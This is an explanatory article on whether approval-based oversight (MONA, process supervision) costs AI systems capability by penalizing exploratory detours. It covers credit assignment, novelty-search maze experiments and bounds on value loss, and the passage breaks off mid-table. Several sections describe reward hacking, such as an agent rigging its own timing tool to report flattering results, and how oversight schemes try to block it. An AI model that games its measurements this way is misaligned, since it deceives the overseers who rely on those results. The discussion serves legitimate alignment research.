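# Does approval-based oversight make AI systems less capable by penalizing exploratory detours?

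## What is approval-based oversight, and how could it penalize detours?

Approval-based oversight is a way of training AI systems in which an overseer (a person, another model or a fixed procedure) scores each step of the work for how useful it looks, before anyone has seen where the step leads. Suppose an agent (a language model that works through a task on its own, running programs and reading their output) has to make a slow program faster. It spends its first hour building a tool that measures how long each part of the program takes to run, which leaves the program as slow as before. The overseer has to score that hour before finding out what the tool will reveal. The hour was well spent if the tool reveals one inefficient loop that takes up most of the running time, but if it reveals nothing, the agent would have done better to start editing.

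The usual alternative is outcome-based training, in which the system finishes the task, someone or something measures the result, and training assigns credit to the earlier steps. Developers still have a reason to consider approval, because a system trained on measured results can learn to improve the measurement in ways nobody wanted, and approval removes much of the incentive to plan this. But the hour of tool-building is a detour, meaning a step that looks unhelpful for the stated goal when the agent takes it, and much of engineering and research consists of detours. If overseers mark them down, the systems they train may end up less capable than systems trained only on outcomes.

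### How a step earns credit

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward. The policy is the system's rule for choosing its next action from what it has seen so far. When the system is a language model, the model itself is the policy. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), for example, the model takes a problem and the steps written so far and produces the next step. The reward is a number given for an action or for the finished job, and training shifts the policy toward actions that earn more of it. The value of a situation is the total reward the policy can expect from that point on. After its hour of tool-building, the agent has gained no speed, but if the tool works, the value of its situation has risen. Judging a detour means estimating that value, which is a forecast rather than a record of reward already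 received.

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which steps were responsible for a result. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on this problem in language models, reports that a typical agent's attempt at a task takes 10 to more than 100 turns, and often more than 100,000 tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). Outcome-based training may give that whole attempt a single score. A common method, group relative policy optimization, has the model attempt the same task several times, subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score, and assigns the difference to every token in that attempt.

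Suppose four attempts speed up the program by factors of 1.1, 1.2, 1.1 and 3, and only the last began by building the measuring tool. The average is 1.6, so every step of the last attempt, including the detour to build the tool, receives +1.4, while steps in the other attempts receive −0.4 or −0.5. The policy becomes more likely to build measuring tools, without anyone having to recognize beforehand that they would be useful.

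The method is crude because it scores every step in an attempt the same. A useless step in the winning attempt also gets +1.4, and Zhang notes that one wrong tool call early in a failed attempt gets the same penalty as each of the dozens of correct actions after it. *My FAULT* (2026) describes a more serious limit: when all the attempts in a group end the same way, there are no differences to learn from. Outcome-based training can credit a detour only after the policy has happened to take it and succeeded, so freedom to explore doesn't guarantee that the system finds anything.

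Under approval-based oversight, the overseer reads each step and scores it immediately. An experienced programmer would recognize the measuring tool as a profiler, a standard tool for this job, and would probably give the hour spent building it a high score. The policy would then learn to build profilers faster than it would from outcomes, because it wouldn't have to discover their benefit by chance first. Approval hurts a detour when the overseer misjudges it, and how much it hurts depends on what else the training counts. Suppose the overseer gives the hour −1 because the program is no faster, and would have given a small direct edit +0.5. In myopic training, only a step's own immediate score reinforces it, so the policy learns to make small edits. If the training also counts later rewards, and the tool leads to a further +3 and the edit to a further +1, the detour totals 2 and the edit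 1.5, so training favors the detour despite its low initial score.

### From approval-directed agents to MONA

In 2014, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described approval-directed agents. Such an agent estimates how highly its overseer would rate each available action after thinking it over at length, then takes the action with the highest estimate, rather than working backward from an outcome. Christiano recognized from the start that this limits performance, because an action has to look good to both the agent and the overseer, so the agent can do no better than the weaker judge of the two allows. For example, an approval-directed chess player makes the moves its overseer thinks are best, even though other moves may be better. He still expected the approach to keep the benefits of goal-directed behavior in most situations, and he hoped that developers could strengthen the overseer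 in step with the agent.

The idea became practical with language models, because they can write out their reasoning in steps that a person can read. In 2022 the research organization Ought framed the choice as between actions that look good in foresight and actions that look good in hindsight. Uesato and colleagues, at DeepMind, ran the first comprehensive comparison on a language task of feedback on reasoning steps, which they called process supervision, and feedback on final answers. On a set of grade-school math problems, process supervision did not reduce accuracy. A model trained on final answers alone got 23.5 percent of the problems wrong, compared with 22.3 percent for a model trained to imitate human-written solutions. The difference in reasoning was larger. Among solutions with correct answers, 19.8 percent of the first model's contained a faulty step, compared with 11.4 percent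 of the second's. This is mild evidence that process supervision doesn't make models less capable, but such an effect would be unlikely to appear in arithmetic, where a wrong step rarely helps anyone reach the right answer. Uesato and colleagues expect the two kinds of feedback to diverge more in other domains.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, combined Christiano's kind of approval with myopic training. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, trains each step on its immediate reward plus the overseer's forecast of its usefulness, and ignores everything that comes later. It is meant to prevent reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score through behavior the designer did not want, especially when the hack requires several steps. In the slow program example, suppose the final evaluator takes its timings from the agent's own measuring tool. Outcome-based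 training then rewards the agent for spending an hour rigging the tool to report flattering times. Farquhar and colleagues argue that scoring each step does not solve this problem by itself if later rewards still flow back to earlier steps. Under MONA, the agent is rewarded for that hour only as much as the overseer thinks it is worth, and an overseer who sees no use for some odd extra code will not reward it.

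This overseer will not reward a legitimate tool either if its use is equally hard to see, because the method withholds credit from any plan the overseer cannot follow, good or bad. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that it would be difficult if not impossible to get a move like "Move 37" from MONA. The Go program AlphaGo played that move in its match against the champion Lee Sedol, and top players first took it for a blunder and later understood it to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose reward hacking they thought developers could still detect and patch. They offered it as preparation for systems with substantially superhuman abilities.

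Agent training in 2026 mostly combines outcome rewards with scores for individual steps. *My FAULT* describes reward at the end of the task as the typical signal and step scores as a growing addition, but warns that learned step rewards are themselves open to reward hacking. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) uses a general-purpose model to judge each step directly, which resembles approval, but training adds this credit to the outcome signal without replacing it. Many other step scores are derived from outcomes, often through a process reward model, which scores the intermediate steps of a language model's reasoning. One early system, Math-Shepherd, samples several continuations from a step and labels the step correct if enough of them reach the right answer. A detour that helps reach the right answer can do well under that test even if it looks pointless to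 a reader. Farquhar and colleagues don't count such labels as approval, because the labels depend on consequences.

### Scoring progress, vetoing steps and checking results

An overseer who watches the intermediate work can grade it by apparent progress, but does not have to grade its usefulness. Grading by apparent progress is the option that directly penalizes a harmless detour. Under it, the hour of tool-building gets a low mark because the program is no faster.

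Overseers could instead veto only unacceptable steps. Farquhar and colleagues describe an agent that manages a data center's workload with full freedom inside a "safe envelope" it may not leave, and a computer-using agent that cannot fully delete a file. Neither restriction would hinder the tool-building agent. Such an envelope is hard to define, though, because in open-ended settings there are usually many ways to bring about the same harm. The human labels that Uesato and colleagues collected are closer to a veto than to a progress score. Their annotators marked the first step that stated something incorrect or that the model would have to undo to reach the solution, so a correct but roundabout step would pass.

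The overseer can also check only the result. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, that was rewarded for correct final answers and for following a simple output format. The developers did not constrain the content of its reasoning because they hypothesized that human-defined reasoning patterns may limit exploration. They also avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because they had seen models exploit them during large-scale training. During training, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Checking results can evidently be enough where an answer key exists, but the rise doesn't show how the same model would have done if a competent overseer had scored its steps.

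People who contrast supervised systems with "unsupervised" ones usually mean systems like DeepSeek-R1-Zero, where nobody scores the intermediate work but something still checks the final result, such as an answer key or a set of tests for finished code. (Elsewhere in machine learning, "unsupervised" means learning from unlabeled data.) Developers can also score the intermediate work by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that graders, the language models that read transcripts and produce scores for training, accidentally had access to the private reasoning of models in training at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

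Vetoes and result checks can still discourage detours indirectly. A rule against installing software might block the measuring tool, and a final score that deducts for length penalizes any long detour. *Never Stop Thinking* (2026) reports the second effect in an agent whose developers applied concision checks to every type of task. The agent learned to explore too little on problems that needed a chain of several tool calls. To correct this, the developers rewarded thoroughness on those problems and brevity only where it did no harm.

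### What it would mean to fall behind

A safer method that reduces capability or takes more time or money has a competitiveness cost, also called an alignment tax. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, divides competitiveness into two parts. Training competitiveness is whether a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could use the training procedure without losing that lead. Performance competitiveness is whether the finished system would do the jobs people want advanced AI for. Hubinger treats both as requirements alongside safety, because a proposal to do nothing would be safe but useless.

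Approval can fail either test. Skilled overseers who read every step are expensive, which hurts training competitiveness even if they never misjudge a detour. If they do misjudge detours, the trained system may never learn to build the measuring tool, and its performance suffers. Uesato and colleagues use computer chip design to illustrate both problems. Developers can optimize a chip's layout against measured power use and area without a theory of what makes a layout good, but giving feedback on each design step would take detailed expert knowledge. They conclude that human understanding has to improve, with help from AI or by other means, for process-based methods to compete in general.

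Whether approval makes AI systems less capable is really a bundle of three claims, and they need different kinds of evidence.

Progress scores can mislead, and this can be shown mathematically. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) proves the exact condition under which an agent that maximizes its total step reward is certain to get the best final outcome. The step rewards must never rank an inferior action first or tied for first. Rewards based only on the local step can break this condition. In the slow program example, a tie in total score between the small edit and the tool is enough to break it if the tool was the better choice at that point.

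Whether real overseers' scores mislead depends on the particular people and models, so no theorem can settle it. The overseer might know what a profiler is, for example. The agent in *Never Stop Thinking* did lose something, but the loss came from a uniform rule about length, not from anyone's forecast of a step's worth. *ProCeedRL* (2026) reports that exploration improves when a critic model watches an agent's steps and the agent refines the poor ones, because a single bad action can bring in misleading observations that spoil later reasoning. It would help to know how often overseers mark down detours that would have proved useful, and whether more capable overseers do so less often.

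The last claim is that the losses from oversight outweigh its gains, which can be false even if the other two claims are true. An overseer who rejects some good detours may also prevent many bad ones and keep the agent from learning to rig its own measurements. Farquhar and colleagues do not assume that the gains are larger. They say this depends on how much harm and benefit would come from strategies that people cannot follow, and on how likely training is to find the harmful and the beneficial ones.

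## How can a measure of progress lead a search away from its goal?

The best-known experiments on misleading measures of progress come from evolutionary computation, which uses search methods loosely modeled on natural selection. An evolutionary search starts with a set of candidates, such as a few hundred small neural networks that each steer a simulated robot. It scores every candidate, keeps the highest-scoring ones, makes slightly altered copies of them, and repeats this for many generations. The score, called fitness, usually measures how close a candidate came to the goal.

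Lehman and Stanley (2011) argued in *Abandoning Objectives* that a measure of progress toward a goal may fail to reward the steps needed to reach it. One small change rarely solves a hard problem, so the search has to pass through stepping stones, intermediate results that lead to better ones but need not resemble the goal. Their example is the finger trap, a woven tube that tightens around a finger at each end when the wearer pulls. To escape, the wearer must first push the fingers together, which seems to trap them further. A search that scored each attempt by how far apart the fingers had moved would immediately reject pushing. Segal and Sipper (2022) give a more everyday example in *Adaptive Combination of a Genetic Algorithm and Novelty Search for Deep Neuroevolution*. Someone going to the hundredth floor makes immediate progress on the stairs but none while waiting for the elevator.

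Lehman and Stanley call an objective deceptive, without implying intent, when it points the search the wrong way. The search ends up at a local optimum, where every small change lowers the score though much better solutions exist elsewhere. Because only high scorers reproduce, the whole population gathers there and stays.

Researchers already had remedies for this problem, but Lehman and Stanley thought them inadequate. Some methods keep the population varied but still rank candidates by the misleading score. Others lead the search through a series of easier tasks, which works if the designer can identify those tasks in advance. That gets harder as the goal gets more ambitious.

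### How novelty search works

Their alternative was to ignore progress and reward candidates for doing something new. The idea grew out of Picbreeder, a website where users bred pictures with no fixed aim. The textbook chapter *Searching for / utilizing diversity* describes how users reached a picture of a skull through images that looked nothing like one.

Novelty search needs a description of behavior, which is a list of numbers recording what a candidate did. For a robot in a maze, Lehman and Stanley used the two coordinates of the place where it stopped. The designer also chooses a way to measure the distance between two descriptions. The novelty of a candidate x is then its average distance to its k nearest neighbors:

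ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

Here μ₁ is the candidate whose behavior was most similar to that of x, μ₂ the next most similar, and so on. If k is 3, a robot that stops 1, 2 and 3 units from its nearest neighbors in a crowded corner has a novelty of 2, and one that stops 20, 25 and 30 units from its neighbors in an empty corridor has a novelty of 25. Most researchers set k to 15.

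The neighbors come from the current population and from an archive of earlier candidates. A candidate enters the archive if its novelty is above a threshold when it first appears. Without the archive, the population could drift back to an area it had left and be scored as novel again. The most novel candidates then reproduce, and as their descendants crowd into a new area, its novelty falls and the search moves on. The program doesn't use the goal to select candidates, only to determine when to stop the search.

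Lehman and Stanley argue that novelty search differs from trying everything, which would take far too long in any large problem, because a huge number of networks produce a much smaller number of behaviors. Thousands of networks may drive the robot into the same corner, and novelty search counts them all as one behavior. Lehman and Stanley also used an evolutionary method called NEAT, which starts with small networks and gradually adds connections, so simple behaviors tend to come before complicated ones. Once the search has used up the easy ways of hitting the nearest wall, a robot can reach new places only by steering around that wall.

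### The maze and the walking robot

In the maze experiment, each network controlled a robot that had a fixed time to reach the goal. Six sensors measured the distance to nearby walls, and four showed the rough direction of the goal. One version of the search scored networks by fitness, defined as a constant minus the straight-line distance from the robot's final position to the goal. Another scored them by novelty, based on the squared distance between final positions. A third assigned random scores. Lehman and Stanley kept all other settings the same and ran each version 40 times on each maze, with up to 250,000 evaluations (tests of one network) per run.

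*Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) stresses that the maze is a metaphor for search rather than a route-finding task, since the robots cannot see the whole map and evolution has to find a network that can steer them through it.

The medium maze had dead ends that came close to the goal. Fitness search, which measured distance to the goal, and novelty search both solved it in every run, but fitness search took 56,334 evaluations on average and novelty search took 18,274. Random selection solved it in 21 runs. In the hard maze, the search had to pass through areas much farther from the goal before it could get there. Novelty search solved this maze in 39 of 40 runs, fitness search in 3 and random selection in 4, so measuring distance to the goal was no more useful here than selecting at random. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary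 Divergence* (2017) found the same weakness in harder mazes. In the most deceptive one, search by the objective failed in all 100 runs.

In a follow-up test, Lehman and Stanley ran novelty search with fitness as the description of behavior, so that a robot was rewarded for stopping at an unusual distance from the goal, whether near or far. This solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs. Fitness was more useful as a description of behavior than as a measure of progress, but much less useful than the robot's position, because a dead end and a useful corridor can be the same distance from the goal. Simply making the position less precise did little harm. With the maze divided into a grid of only 16 squares, novelty search still solved it, though it needed about three times as many evaluations.

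Lehman and Stanley then tried a harder problem, in which a simulated two-legged robot had to walk as far as possible in 15 seconds. Its network could sense only whether each foot was touching the ground. Walking requires swinging the legs rhythmically, but early attempts usually end in a fall, so a search that selects for distance discards them. Novelty search rewards new ways of falling, and once it has found the simple ones, the robot has to stay upright for a while to do anything new.

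Across 50 runs, the robots evolved for novelty walked 4.04 meters on average, and those evolved for distance walked 2.88 meters. The best novelty robot walked 13.7 meters and the best distance robot 6.8 meters. Four in five novelty runs produced a rhythmic gait, while more than two in five distance runs converged on gaits of fewer than four steps.

### What novelty search depends on

Novelty search's success in the hard maze depended heavily on the outer walls. Lehman and Stanley removed two of them and ran each search 100 times. Novelty search now solved the maze in 5 runs and fitness-based search in 2, a difference that was not statistically significant. Robots could now leave the maze and keep earning novelty indefinitely by stopping at slightly different points in the empty space outside, so they no longer had to learn to navigate to reach new places.

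Lehman and Stanley point out that searching by fitness did no better, so the failure of novelty search is no reason to return to the objective. That is fair, but the result also undercuts any general case for free exploration. Programming and research look more like the open maze than the closed one, because infinitely many programs are new but useless.

Novelty search also relies on the designer to judge which kinds of difference are worth exploring, even though the designer doesn't need to know which step comes next. Someone had to choose the robot's final position as the basis for comparison, and the goal was itself a position. The textbook chapter describes a study that varied this choice. Descriptions related to the goal, such as final position, helped the search overcome deception. With an unrelated description, the direction the robot faced most often, searching for novelty alone did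 worse than pursuing the objective.

Another weakness of novelty search is that it does not reward improving a solution once it has found one. A second robot that reaches the goal faster ends in the same place as the first, so its speed adds nothing to its score. Lehman and Stanley suggest refining promising results with an ordinary objective, and they warn against concluding that novelty search is "better" than search by objectives.

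### Mixing novelty with the objective

Later experiments mostly support a mixture. In *Improving Exploration in Evolution Strategies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Conti, Madhavan and colleagues (2017) trained much larger networks to control a simulated humanoid that earned reward for distance. On open ground, searching for reward alone gave better final results than searching for novelty alone or for an equal mix of the two. They then placed a three-sided enclosure in front of the starting point, so walking straight ahead led into a trap. Searching for reward alone got stuck there in all ten runs. Searching for novelty alone escaped but made slow progress afterward, and the equal mix beat both.

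They also tested an adaptive mix, which starts with reward alone, gives novelty more weight when progress stalls, and shifts back when progress resumes. It performed best with the trap in place and about as well as reward alone on open ground, which makes it attractive to anyone who doesn't know beforehand whether an objective is deceptive.

Twelve Atari video games gave a less tidy picture. Novelty alone beat reward alone in only two of them. Conti and colleagues had seen reward alone get stuck early in five games, and in each of those the equal mix scored higher. In most of the others it scored lower, since the effort spent on exploring brought no benefit. The median scores for four of the games show how much the answer depends on the problem:

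| Game | Reward alone | Novelty alone | Equal mix | Adaptive mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frostbite | 367 | 250 | 2,979 | 3,785 |
| Seaquest | 960 | 1,045 | 2,330 | 960 |
| Alien | 3,284 | 1,125 | 2,186 | 4,846 |
| Zaxxon | 9,885 | 1,762 | 6,723 | 7,303 |

In Seaquest the player controls a submarine with a limited supply of air. Agents trained on reward alone dived to the bottom, shot fish and never came up. Surfacing is a small detour that gives up points at first but allows a much longer game. The adaptive mix got stuck in the same way because it changed its weights too slowly. When Conti and colleagues let it adjust five times as often, it did as well as the equal mix.

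*Devising Effective Novelty Search Algorithms* (Gomes, Mariano and Christensen, 2015) compared several hybrids of novelty and fitness across six mazes, with 30 runs of each method in each maze. In one open maze, 99.5 percent of the space a robot could reach was irrelevant to the goal. Two hybrids solved the mazes significantly more often than the other methods, including fitness alone and novelty alone. One added the two scores with equal weight, and the other treated them as separate objectives and kept candidates that offered a good trade-off. A mix with 75 percent novelty was hardly better than novelty alone. Rewarding novelty only in candidates above a minimum fitness, a variant of minimal criteria novelty search, also didn't help much overall.

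Combining the two scores is now a recognized form of the method. *Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative Discovery* (2026) separates "pure" novelty search, for collecting novel solutions, from "novelty-augmented" optimization, which also uses the objective. Other methods keep the best candidate found for each kind of behavior, and some self-improving agents keep a similar archive of their earlier versions.

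Despite these results, the objective is still useful. Following it alone misleads the search, but ignoring it often wastes effort, and in many problems the waste is large.

### From straight lines to informed overseers

Straight-line distance to the goal is a poor measure of progress through a maze because it doesn't account for the walls. Lehman and Stanley note that in a maze without deceptive obstacles, the same measure would improve steadily all the way to the goal.

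An overseer who knew where the walls were would measure the length of the remaining path instead of the straight-line distance. Suppose a dead end is 10 units from the goal in a straight line but 90 on foot, while a spot in the right corridor is 40 in a straight line and 50 on foot. Straight-line distance gives the dead end the better score, even though the robot would have farther to travel from there. Under path length, a robot that turns away from the goal to get around a wall is making progress. The search could still stall if no small change to a network took the robot farther along the path, but the score would never lead it into a dead end.

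Approval is meant to work like path length. The agent gets credit for building the profiler according to how much closer the tool should bring it to a faster program. The maze experiments tested a measure without that foresight. They show that a plausible measure of progress can be worthless, but not how often an overseer who knows about most of the obstacles would be wrong. Lehman and Stanley claim that stepping stones become harder to identify as goals become more ambitious, which is a reason to expect overseers to make more errors on difficult research than on routine programming. Their experiments didn't test this, because they had no overseers.

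The experiments also did not compare approval with outcome-based training. Fitness in the maze was an outcome, measured after the robot had stopped, so a robot that first moved away from the goal and then reached it got the full score. The search lost networks that had learned only the first half of the route, because their runs ended farther from the goal than runs that finished in a dead end. Outcome-based training that gives partial credit for near misses carries the same risk. An agent rewarded for measured speed would get nothing for a half-built profiler if it ran out of time at that point.

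Rewarding only complete success keeps a measure of progress from misleading a search, but it also removes most of the guidance. Segal and Sipper built a maze in which the direct route ran into an obstacle, and they scored robots in two ways. Under one, a robot lost points at every moment in proportion to its distance from the exit, so backing out of the obstacle lowered its score. Under the other, it lost one point at every moment until it escaped, regardless of its position. The second method could not lead a robot into the obstacle, but it gave the same score to a robot one small change away from escaping as to one that had not tried. An ordinary evolutionary search therefore had no guidance until some robot escaped by chance.

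An overseer with good foresight could supply the missing guidance by crediting the robot for backing out, even before any robot had reached the exit. But if the overseer's foresight were poor, their approval would lead the robot astray again.

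## When does acting on an overseer's forecasts lose value?

An agent trained on approval acts on its overseer's estimates of value, and researchers have studied agents that act on faulty value estimates since at least the 1980s. An error in an estimate reduces value only if it changes which action scores highest. The size of the loss then depends on how much better the rejected action was, how often the mistake recurs, and whether later experience can correct it.

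### The two objectives

Ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA both train an agent to choose the highest-scoring action a in each situation s. They differ in how they score the future. In simplified notation, the scores are:

Ordinary reinforcement learning: r(s, a) + γ × E[V(s′)]

MONA: r(s, a) + A(s, a)

Here r(s, a) is the immediate reward, s′ is the situation the action leads to, and V(s′) is the value of that situation. E is the average over chance outcomes. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 9 if it arrives one step later and as 8.1 if it arrives two steps later. A(s, a) is the overseer's approval of the action.

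Ordinary reinforcement learning estimates V from the rewards that the agent collected on earlier attempts, whereas A has to be a forecast.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA give the agent different incentives. An agent has an incentive to control something if a chain of cause and effect runs from its action, through that thing, to a reward that counts in its training. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, such chains run through every later situation and reward. Under MONA they end at the current step, so the agent gains nothing by setting up a later reward, whether by building a profiler or rigging one. It can still gain by influencing the approval, for example by making a useless step look promising.

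### Scoring one detour

Suppose that editing the slow program directly gives a reward of 6. Building a profiler first gives −1 and then 10, for a total of 9. (For simplicity, γ is 1, so later rewards count in full.) The overseer knows the reward for direct editing but expects the profiler to yield only 5. Direct editing therefore scores 6 and the profiler scores −1 + 5 = 4, so the agent learns to edit directly and gets 3 less than it would have with the profiler.

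The overseer's forecast affects the result only by falling on one side or the other of a threshold:

| Yield the overseer expects | Score of the detour | What the agent does | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | Edits directly | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | Edits directly | 3 |
| 6.9 | 5.9 | Edits directly | 3 |
| 7.1 | 6.1 | Builds the profiler | 0 |
| 15 | 14 | Builds the profiler | 0 |

The agent takes the detour only if the overseer expects it to yield more than 7. If the overseer's forecast is 2.9 too low, the agent still takes the detour and loses nothing. If the forecast is 3.1 too low, the agent skips the detour and loses as much as it would if the overseer saw no use for the tool at all. The average error of an overseer's forecasts is therefore a poor guide to how much value the agent loses. The agent would still take a detour that beats the direct route by 50 even if the overseer misjudged it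 fairly badly, unless the overseer missed the whole point of it, in which case the error would be as large as the benefit.

Overestimating a detour's value can also make the agent do worse. If the profiler would have yielded only 3 but the overseer expects 8, the agent builds it, earns 2 and loses 4. An overseer therefore can't make up for poor foresight by approving detours more readily.

Most detours have uncertain results, so the overseer's forecast for each is an average over several possible outcomes. If the profiler yields either 10 or nothing, the overseer has to think it more than 70 percent likely to work before the agent will build it. But if the agent can return to direct editing after a failure and still earn 6, failure leaves it worse off only by the 1 it used to build the tool, and the required probability falls to 25 percent. A competent overseer should approve many detours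 of this kind even though it expects most of them to fail.

An agent trained on outcomes could correct the overseer's mistake by trying the profiler a few times and earning 9. Under MONA, even if the agent built the profiler by chance a thousand times and collected the 10 every time, training would credit that 10 to the later step that earned it. The score for building the profiler would stay at 4 until the overseer changed the forecast.

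### What perfect and expert forecasts guarantee

Farquhar and colleagues prove two results about how well an agent trained this way can do. One shows that MONA produces an optimal policy when approval equals the optimal value function, so that A is the value of the next situation to an agent that acts as well as possible from then on. In the example, the overseer would forecast 10, the detour would score 9, and the agent would build the profiler. The proof uses the standard fact that a policy is optimal overall if, in every situation, it picks the best action on the assumption that all later actions will be the best ones. With ideal approval, MONA's score equals the quantity that such a policy maximizes. Short-sighted training therefore doesn't reduce capability by itself, because good enough forecasts can supply all the foresight the agent needs.

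"Optimal" here refers to the reward as the designers wrote it. If the final evaluator takes its timings from the agent's own tool, the optimal policy is to rig the tool, and an overseer whose forecasts matched the optimal value function would approve of the rigging. MONA protects against reward hacking only if the overseer's forecasts leave out the reward a hack would gain. In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues did this by basing approval on the value function of a policy that already behaved as intended.

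The other result assumes the overseer is an imperfect expert. Approval is now the value of the next situation if the expert takes over there, so at each step the agent picks the action that would turn out best if the expert finished the job. Farquhar and colleagues prove that this agent does at least as well as the expert from every starting point. The expert's own next action is among the options, so the agent's choice is at least as good, and choosing this way at every later step cannot make the result worse. They describe this as a one-step improvement on the expert, whereas imitation is a "0-step" improvement.

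What the agent can gain from that one step depends on what the expert would do with the result of a detour. An expert who can read a profiler's output but would never think of building one would earn the 10 once the tool exists, so the detour scores 9 and the agent surpasses the expert. An expert who can't read the output would go back to editing by hand with an hour gone and earn 5, so the detour scores 4. The agent therefore edits directly and earns 6, the same as the expert would have. The theorem holds, but the agent misses the better plan because it requires two departures in a row from the expert's practice, and the score accounts for only one at a time.

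Both theorems also assume that training finds the highest-scoring action, and this assumption can fail too. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that, in small pilot runs, agents trained with a learned, imperfect overseer showed the intended behavior only 11.9 percent of the time, compared with 99.9 percent for agents that had perfect approval and far more training.

### How large the loss can get

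For forecasts that are wrong by a limited amount, Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, tightened an earlier result by Dimitri Bertsekas. Suppose that the forecast of every situation's value is within ε of its optimal value. An agent that always picks the action with the highest score on those forecasts then loses at most

2γε / (1 − γ)

compared with an optimal agent.

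The bound follows from looking at a single decision and then repeating it. The overseer may underrate the result of the best action by ε and overrate the result of a worse one by ε. The worse action can then win if it is behind by no more than 2ε, or 2γε after discounting, since the forecasts concern the next situation. If the agent makes an equally bad choice at every later step, the total loss is 2γε + γ × 2γε + γ² × 2γε and so on, which adds up to the bound. (If the overseer scores whole actions and those scores are off by at most ε, Singh and Yee show that the bound is 2ε/(1 − γ), which is slightly larger.)

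Suppose each step earns a reward between 0 and 1. The most that any agent can earn is then 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 if γ is 0.9 and 100 if γ is 0.99. Take an overseer whose forecasts are never off by more than 1 percent of that maximum:

| Discount factor γ | Largest possible total | Largest error ε | Bound on the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.1 | 1.8 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1 | 198 |

With the shorter horizon, the agent loses at most 18 percent of the maximum, but with the longer one, the bound exceeds the largest possible loss and so guarantees nothing. A discount factor of 0.99 gives substantial weight to rewards about 100 steps away, and Zhang's survey found agent tasks of that length. The theorem can't rule out that approval fails on such tasks, even with an overseer far more accurate than any real one is likely to be, but it doesn't show that approval does fail.

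The course notes *Upper bounds on policy loss* describe this bound as quite likely to be loose. That is reasonable for most problems, since the loss gets that large only if the errors keep favoring the worse step, but this can happen. Suppose an agent can either keep making small edits, each of which wastes slightly less than 1.8, or switch to a better approach that wastes nothing from then on. The overseer overrates the agent's prospects with the old approach by 1 and underrates them with the new one by 1. With γ = 0.9, another small edit scores slightly more than −1.8 + 0.9 = −0.9, while switching scores 0 − 0.9 = −0.9. The agent makes the edit, then faces the same choice with the same forecasts, so it keeps making edits. Its discounted losses add up to almost 18, which is the bound for an error of 1. A persistent bias against one kind of step can therefore cause much more loss than an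 isolated misjudgment of the same size.

A forecasting error does no harm if it affects every option equally. In *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021) proved for a closely related method that adding the same constant to every forecast leaves the loss unchanged. An overseer who is equally pessimistic about all approaches will train the same agent as an accurate overseer, but one who is pessimistic only about unfamiliar approaches will train a different agent.

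Singh and Yee point out two limits of their result. The error ε is the largest over all situations, and computing it requires knowing the optimal values. A small loss in discounted reward also doesn't always mean that the agent nearly succeeded. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives after 40 steps counts for only about 0.15, so an agent could miss the reward at the end of a long detour and lose almost no discounted reward.

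### What accurate approval saves

An agent trained on approval can at best match an agent that has already learned everything it can from outcomes. But an agent trained on outcomes has to find the detour before it can learn from it. Suppose that building and using the profiler takes four steps, that the agent receives no reward until the last one, and that an untrained agent tries each correct step with probability 0.1. It then completes all four about once in 10,000 attempts (0.1⁴ = 0.0001).

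An accurate overseer can reward the first step as soon as the agent tries it, which takes about 10 attempts. If the agent then takes that step reliably, it needs about 10 more attempts to find the second, and so on, for a total of roughly 40. Real training needs many more than one example of each step with either method. The gap widens quickly as the detour gets longer. Eight such steps would take about 80 attempts with accurate approval and 100 million without it.

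Laud and DeJong (2003), in *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, explain this kind of saving with the idea of a "reward horizon", the distance an agent has to look ahead. Extra rewards can shorten that distance, which focuses the agent's exploration on a critical part of the problem.

The saving depends heavily on how likely the agent is to try the detour at the start. A language model trained on thousands of programming guides may try each step with probability 0.8. It would then complete the four-step detour in about 41 percent of attempts, so outcome-based training could reinforce it quickly. Approval helps most with detours that the agent would rarely try by itself but that the overseer can still recognize.

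Under myopic training, the overseer also has to recognize the value of every step in the detour, because badly underrating one is enough to stop the agent. If the overseer judged each of the four steps correctly with probability 0.9, independently of the others, the agent would complete the detour about 66 percent of the time. With probability 0.5 per step, that falls to about 6 percent. An overseer who understood the overall plan would do better, since the judgments would no longer be independent.

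### Forecasts that later rewards can overrule

Developers can use an overseer's forecasts to speed up learning without making them final. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied reward shaping, which means adding extra rewards to guide an agent. In potential-based shaping, the designer gives each situation s a number Φ(s), its potential, which can be an overseer's forecast of its value. Moving from s to s′ then earns the agent an extra reward of

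γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

so the agent gains when its prospects appear to improve and pays when they appear to get worse. Later rewards still flow back to earlier steps in the usual way.

In the profiler example, let the potential be 6 at the start, 5 once the tool exists (the overseer's mistaken forecast), and 0 when the job is finished:

| | Direct editing | Building the tool | Using the tool | Whole detour |
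|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 6 | −1 | 10 | 9 |
| Extra reward | −6 | −1 | −5 | −6 |
| Shaped reward | 0 | −2 | 5 | 3 |

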